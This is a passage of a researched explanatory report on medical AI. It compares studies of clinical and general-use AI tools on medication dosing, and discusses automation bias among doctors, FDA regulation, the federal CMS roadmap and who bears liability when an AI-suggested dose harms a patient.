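OpenEvidence disputed Doximity's score. In an email to Lazarus, reported in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (2026), chief executive Daniel Nadler argued that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. He also pointed out that the study had not been peer reviewed.

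Wu and colleagues acknowledge repeating the test for one company, which told them during the manual testing that it was in the middle of updating its system and asked for another test. They show both results but don't name the company. Nadler's remark suggests that it was Doximity, but no source found so far confirms this. Searches also found no direct reply to Nadler from Doximity or the researchers. The closest Chen came to one was telling Palmer that the rivalry between companies was "just not the point".

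The objection is reasonable in principle, because a case typed into an ordinary app may stay on the company's servers, and the company could study it before the next round. For the automated tests, the researchers asked the clinical companies for connections that stored no data. They also checked for memorization by comparing scores on the 30% of cases they had published with scores on the 70% they had kept private. No system did much better on the published cases, as it would have if it had memorized them.

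However, that comparison would not catch a company that had saved all 100 cases from a manual test, because its scores on both groups would rise. The company would still lack the private grading lists, which would limit the benefit. There is no evidence that any company did this. The same concern applies to every product that the researchers tested by hand before its automated test, whether or not the company asked for a repeat.

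### The case for general-use models

Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health reported the opposite result in *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (Nature Medicine, June 12, 2026). The general-use models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the clinical products OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on all three tests.

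One test used 500 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. TechTarget reported that Gemini got 97.4% right, GPT 94.2%, Claude 90.2%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. Claude's lead over OpenEvidence was three questions. MedQA is also public, so the general-use models may have learned the answers in training. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the study's peer reviewers raised this problem.

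Another test used 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with grading rubrics. OpenAI's model scored highest. AI models graded the answers, and Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, told Palmer that such graders tend to favor models that resemble them.

The researchers added the third test to address the reviewers' concerns. They took 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians judged the answers on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had produced them. Three physicians judged each answer. OpenEvidence only tied with the AI summaries in Google's search results, which the researchers had included as an extra comparison.

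This is the strongest part of the study. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Adam Rodman, neither of whom worked on the study, both told Spichak they found this part the most compelling. Rodman is also one of NOHARM's senior authors, so this opinion doesn't simply favor the result of Rodman's own work.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged that the NYU group had a conflict of interest because the group was developing its own clinical AI and had asked OpenEvidence for API access, which the company refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, replied that the authors had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results.

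Wolters Kluwer, which makes UpToDate, objected that other researchers could not reproduce the sample. The NYU group had published its rubric and some example questions, but not all 100. Keeping questions private stops AI companies from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the selection was fair. ARISE compromised by publishing 30% of its cases, which allows some checking.

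OpenEvidence also sought a new comparison, contacting another group of researchers three days after the NYU paper came out. They published their results less than two weeks later. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence users and 187 from HealthBench. They rated OpenEvidence above three general-use models on five measures, including accuracy and the quality of its sources.

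None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the user questions, helped design and run the data collection, and paid the physicians. The questions may also have favored OpenEvidence, since regular users learn what a product is good at and ask it those kinds of questions.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Questions | Grading | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1,100 tasks from requests to specialists | Expert lists of helpful and harmful actions | Clinical products |
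| Vishwanath and colleagues | 1,000 benchmark questions and 100 from NYU doctors | Benchmark scoring; blinded physicians for the 100 | General-use models |
| Feng and colleagues | 620 from OpenEvidence users and 187 from HealthBench | Blinded physicians comparing answers | OpenEvidence |

The most plausible explanation is that NOHARM and the NYU physicians tended to catch different mistakes. Physicians reading a fluent answer can easily miss what it leaves out. NOHARM's graders have a list of what each answer should contain, and most of the severe errors they find are omissions. Physicians could therefore prefer a general-use model's answers even if those answers leave out more of the critical advice. Ghassemi told Spichak that fluent, conversational models have an advantage when physicians rank whole answers.

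This explanation is incomplete, because the NYU physicians did consider completeness and safety, and Feng's physicians also compared answers but preferred OpenEvidence. Differences in the questions probably contributed too. Oermann told Palmer that NYU doctors tended to ask short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. When a long question describes a complicated patient, a product has to search for more information and can miss more of it.

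The NYU study and NOHARM's automated test also covered different products. OpenEvidence was the only clinical product in both, so UpToDate's poor results at NYU don't contradict anything in NOHARM. The general-use models in NOHARM included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which were newer than those at NYU. That should have made it harder for the clinical products to outperform them, so the age of the models doesn't explain why the results disagree unless OpenEvidence improved even faster.

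OpenEvidence released three new models for clinicians in September, and its Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). A difference of a few points on that exam is now little help in choosing a product.

The choice between "specialized" and "general" AI is also less clear than the companies' marketing suggests. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians compared the company's assistant with other AI tools and rated 67% of their preferred answers as nearly the same as the alternative or only slightly better. Doximity said this was expected because the products use similar language models.

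Both sides of the argument may be partly right. Ghassemi told Spichak that large general models often outperform smaller ones made for a single field. But a clinical product can use a large general model and add medical sources, instructions and calculators. Those additions can help, but Oermann warned that a product can also retrieve the wrong references.

### What the studies leave open about doses

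Neither group appears to have published a separate error rate for doses, but NOHARM includes doses in its lists of actions, such as 100 mg of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin twice a day for five days. An answer with the right drug but a different dose or duration gets half credit. A model that recommends seven days of treatment and one that recommends ten times the dose could both get half credit, unless the list includes the overdose as a separate harmful action.

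The NOHARM rankings stayed broadly the same when Wu and colleagues removed all medication actions from the scoring, so a product could apparently do well without being especially good with medicines. The cases are mostly puzzling but non-urgent outpatient problems, so the results may not apply to hospital tasks such as replacing potassium or dosing antibiotics in kidney failure.

The NYU results don't measure dosing accuracy separately either. The 100 questions from doctors covered medications among other topics, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and the physicians graded each answer as a whole. On a multiple-choice exam like MedQA, any question about a dose would include the correct dose among the options.

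The dosing tests in the previous section are more relevant, although they are small. OpenEvidence beat the general-use models in both direct comparisons, but it gave a dangerous dose in another study. Rodman told Spichak that OpenEvidence is good for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and that a general-use model is better for a second opinion on a difficult case. That is one doctor's practice, but it fits how these products work, because a good reference helps most when the answer is already written down.

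ARISE could use the answers it already has to count how often each system got the drug right but the dose wrong, and to report how far off those doses were.

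## Who catches a wrong dose before it reaches a patient?

A wrong dose in an AI answer harms a patient only if somebody acts on it. In a clinic or hospital, a doctor, an ordering system, a pharmacist and a nurse might each stop it. At home, the person who asked the chatbot may be the only one who sees the answer.

### The checks in a clinic

Most US doctors now use AI at work. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, 81% of physicians said they did, up from 38% in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) covers a November survey in which more than half said they use it daily. Doximity ran that survey and benefits if AI use looks normal, but the AMA also found widespread use. Neither figure measures how many doctors ask AI about doses.

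Suppose one of these doctors asks about the 80-year-old woman with a clot in her leg, and the model recommends enoxaparin 60 mg every 12 hours. Because of her weak kidneys, she should get 60 mg once a day. Each check has a plausible way to miss the error:

| Check | What it can catch | Why it could miss this error |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A dose that doesn't suit the patient or the diagnosis | The dose is the usual one for a clot |
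| Ordering system | Doses above a set limit, and some kidney problems and interactions | The daily total is below the general limit, or the doctor overrides the alert |
| Pharmacist | Interactions, wrong strengths and unusual doses | A pharmacy outside the hospital may not have her creatinine |
| Nurse | A mismatch between the order and the drug, patient or time | The syringe matches the order |

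The woman is being treated at home, so she or a relative would probably give the injections, and the pharmacist would be the last professional to see the dose. In hospital, a nurse would also see it, and the pharmacist could usually look up her blood tests.

Hospital staff missed many errors long before AI. In a 1995 study of two Boston hospitals, David Bates and colleagues examined errors that harmed patients or could have. Staff intercepted 48% of the errors made in ordering a drug, but none of those made in giving it. Kenneth Barker and colleagues watched nurses give drugs at 36 US hospitals and nursing facilities and reported in 2002 that 19% of doses involved an error. Most were mistimed or skipped doses. The researchers judged 7% of the errors potentially harmful, which is a little over 1% of all doses. In English family practices, a 2012 study led by Tony Avery found a prescribing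 or monitoring error in about 5% of prescribed items and a severe error in about 1 in 550 items.

These figures are old, and many hospitals have since added computerized ordering and barcode scanners. The figures still give a rough baseline for judging AI. They also suggest that a wrong dose from a chatbot is relatively likely to be caught, because it comes before the order is written, when the most people still have a chance to notice it.

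Safety researchers compare such a series of checks to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an error reaches the patient when the holes line up, as Stanford pediatrician Daniel Tawfik explains in Waikar (2025), *An AI “Copilot” Can Reduce Prescription Errors That Put Patients at Risk*. If three checks each miss half of all errors, and they do so independently, the share that gets through is:

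0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%

The enoxaparin error would probably get through more often than that, because the checks are not independent. The doctor, the ordering system and the pharmacist could all accept the dose because it looks normal. Tiredness also makes staff more likely to miss an error. In unpublished research, Tawfik found that a health worker's risk of making an error rises by about 3% for every five hours worked.

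AI can also add a layer of protection. MEDIC, the Stanford model that turns prescriptions into directions for patients, cut near-misses by about a third in a test with Amazon Pharmacy's system, Waikar reports. A near-miss here is a mistake that a pharmacist's audit should catch before the patient gets the directions.

### Do doctors notice when the AI is wrong?

The doctor's check matters most because only the doctor sees the AI's answer. Anyone who checks the dose later sees an ordinary prescription with a doctor's name on it.

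Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. A trial registration, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists several likely causes. Doctors may be tired from long shifts, put speed ahead of thoroughness, trust the technology too much, or let it think for them. When several people share responsibility, each may also assume somebody else has checked.

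The most direct experiment on catching errors appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. Junior clinicians worked through simulated cases that included hallucinations from GPT-4o. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that they detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and that 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. Senior doctors might do better, and the hallucinations covered medical information in general, not only doses.

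Another trial tested how wrong advice affects doctors' decisions. The researchers gave six invented cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The physicians could choose to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. Ashoo reports 90% accuracy with error-free advice and 76% with flawed advice.

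If the flawed advice affected only the physicians who read it, the average drop among them would be about 20 percentage points (14 ÷ 0.7). This estimate is rough because physicians who chose to consult ChatGPT may have differed from those who didn't.

Ashoo also writes that AI training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't establish that because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the problem.

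Doctors can still benefit from AI overall. In an earlier trial with 92 physicians and five complex cases, those who had GPT-4 as well as ordinary references made better management decisions than those with references alone, as NEJM Clinician reports. The two trials are compatible. Take some invented numbers, in which doctors working alone get 85% of doses right, doctors with correct AI advice get 95%, and doctors with wrong advice get 60%. If the AI is right nine times out of ten, the overall result is:

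0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%

The doctors do better with AI than without it, but when the AI gives them wrong advice, their patients do much worse than they would have without AI. A better model gives wrong advice less often. It may also make doctors less likely to catch the errors that remain, because a doctor who has seen 200 correct doses in a row has little reason to check the next one.

A dose is easier to check than most medical advice. Ashoo points out that an AI can cite real studies, describe each one accurately and still combine them into a wrong conclusion, and that a doctor may have to redo the whole analysis to find out. Checking the enoxaparin dose takes a minute or two with the label, the woman's weight and her creatinine clearance. But the doctor has to suspect the dose or check every dose as a habit.

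### When the doctor's and the chatbot's errors add up

*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a late 2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up, though people often assume that a doctor and a chatbot will correct each other.

Which of them is right depends on how the doctor uses the chatbot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor overlooks a patient's kidney function in 10% of cases, that a chatbot given the kidney test results ignores them in 10%, and that these errors are independent.

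If the doctor works out the dose first, then asks the chatbot and looks into any disagreement, the error survives only when both make it:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

If the doctor types in a description of the patient and accepts the answer, either mistake is enough. The doctor may leave out the creatinine, or the chatbot may ignore it:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, or 19%

The second way of working produces nearly twice as many errors as the doctor alone and 19 times as many as a proper comparison, but it is tempting because it is faster.

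The 1% figure is also optimistic, because doctors and models tend to make similar mistakes. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in *NEJM AI* in which models showed the same cognitive biases as practicing doctors, in many cases more strongly. If the doctor and the model both fail to account for kidney function in the same cases, comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

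AI that reads the patient's record would remove some of these errors. Seugling reports that in December 2026, OpenEvidence began offering US practices a free version that connects to patient records. The company published no data on that version's accuracy. A doctor who believes a connected product has already reviewed everything may check even less.

### At home

Someone with a headache who asks a chatbot how much acetaminophen to take skips the entire chain of checks. A US shopper can buy the drug in a supermarket without speaking to a pharmacist. A leftover prescription drug went through the chain once, but for an earlier illness and perhaps for a different family member.

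The package label is then the main safeguard, and it works only if the person reads it and applies it to everything they are taking. Suppose someone with flu asks for the maximum dose of acetaminophen, and the chatbot correctly answers 1,000 mg four times a day. The person is also taking a cold medicine four times a day, without realizing that each dose contains 650 mg of acetaminophen:

4 × 1,000 + 4 × 650 = 6,600 mg

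The patient's daily acetaminophen dose is 65% above the usual 4,000 mg limit. The chatbot answered the question correctly, but it should have asked about other medicines, as a pharmacist might have. The patient may also get no early warning, because an acetaminophen overdose can cause few symptoms on the first day while it damages the liver.

Doctors in the AMA's survey supported patients using AI for basic questions about medication and general health, Pennic reports. That seems reasonable for many questions, since the alternative is often a web search or a guess. But even a basic question can involve a serious risk. Acetaminophen, for example, is a familiar drug, but an overdose is dangerous.

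Patients can now also link their health records to ChatGPT, according to Seugling. The records could help a chatbot detect weak kidneys or an interaction with a prescribed drug. They are less likely to help with the cold medicine, which may never appear in them because people buy it without a prescription.

Some people have come to harm after asking chatbots about substances, although the best-known cases are not simple dosing errors. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what ChatGPT had advised. In January 2026, the news site SFGate reported that a 19-year-old Californian had died of an overdose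 after months of asking ChatGPT about recreational drugs, including how much to take. He had combined several substances, so it is hard to link his death to any single answer.

Similar cases in clinics would be harder to recognize. A doctor's question to a chatbot may not appear in the patient's record, so a hospital investigating an overdose could attribute it to an ordinary prescribing mistake.

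### What the FDA regulates

The FDA oversees software that counts as a medical device, but much of the AI in health care doesn't meet that definition, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The agency has authorized more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026).

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, draws the line for software that supports medical decisions. Such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

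- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records, drug labels or guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A product that shows a doctor an enoxaparin dose beside the label it came from has a good case for the exemption. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA also relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as is true of many doses.

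Software that recommends doses to patients doesn't meet the third condition, but a general-use model may fall outside the device rules for another reason. Whether a product is a device depends on its intended use. Regulators judge that largely from how the company presents the product, and a company can say that its chatbot is not for medical treatment. The patient at home, who has the fewest other checks, may therefore also be using the product with the least medical regulation.

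The fourth condition requires that doctors be able to review the basis for a dose, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that many won't review it, or won't notice the problem if they do.

The rules may change. An FDA official said in June 2026 that the agency would soon publish ideas for public comment, according to GovCIO's *HHS Identifies Three Priorities for Clinical AI Adoption*. By November, the FDA was considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework.

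### The federal roadmap

On November 13, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services published an eight-page plan called *A Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*. Its safety standard for clinical AI is "better than today". Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that AI would start with lower-risk uses and get more autonomy as evidence accumulates. In the plan, the agency acknowledges hallucinations and other risks but argues that regulators should weigh them against the delays and avoidable errors of current care.

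That is a sensible principle, since human doctors make many dosing errors. Applying it to doses requires choosing a baseline. If family doctors make errors in 5% of prescriptions, an AI that makes errors in 4% is better than the doctors. But pharmacists catch some of the doctors' errors. If they catch half, errors reach patients in only 2.5% of prescriptions, and the same AI would be worse than today's system if its doses went straight to patients. The severity of the errors also matters.

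The roadmap sets a direction but creates no binding rules. It devotes only two sentences to liability and predicts that clearer pathways will "naturally lead to clearer ownership of liability", according to Loading Dose AI's *Ten AI uses in anesthesia. Two are ready for cautious use* (2026).

### Who pays when a dose causes harm

For now, responsibility falls mostly on the doctor. Ashoo quotes the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, as writing in 2024 that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving heart-screening software, the developer avoided liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. AI companies that tell users to confirm every answer with a professional could try a similar defense.

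The AMA wants to move more of this burden to vendors. In October 2026, it published a brief that gives doctors, developers and health organizations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief also targets indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Under such a clause, a hospital might agree to cover the vendor's legal costs if a patient sues.

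The AMA followed with a formal policy in November, announced in *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*. It says the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable if a defective AI product harms a patient even though the doctor used it as intended and exercised sound judgment. A hospital or insurer that required the product should share the liability. The AMA also wants to protect doctors who decline to follow an AI's recommendation, and to require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose performance data.

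The AMA represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in this position, and none of it is law. There is still a good argument for it. A vendor can find and fix a fault that affects thousands of prescriptions, while each doctor sees only a few of them. Deciding what counts as sound judgment would be hard. If a doctor accepts the double dose of enoxaparin without checking the woman's kidney function, the vendor could reasonably argue that any careful doctor would have checked.

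Doctors also face a legal risk when they disagree with AI. Mock jurors in simulated trials considered radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer (Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the condition (72.9% of the time for the bleed and 78.7% for the cancer) than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

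If a doctor overrides a flag from a dose check and is wrong, a patient's lawyer could show the record of that override to a jury. This risk gives doctors a reason to take flags seriously, but also to accept false ones and change doses that were correct. Doctors could defend reasonable overrides more easily if vendors published their false alarm rates.

Some researchers expect the doctor's role as a safeguard to shrink. Epocrates, a medical reference company, reports that Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon outperform doctors who use AI at five cognitive medical tasks. If they are right, a doctor who reviews every dose could make care worse by overruling correct answers. The law is not ready for AI to work without a doctor, because both regulation and liability are based on human supervision.
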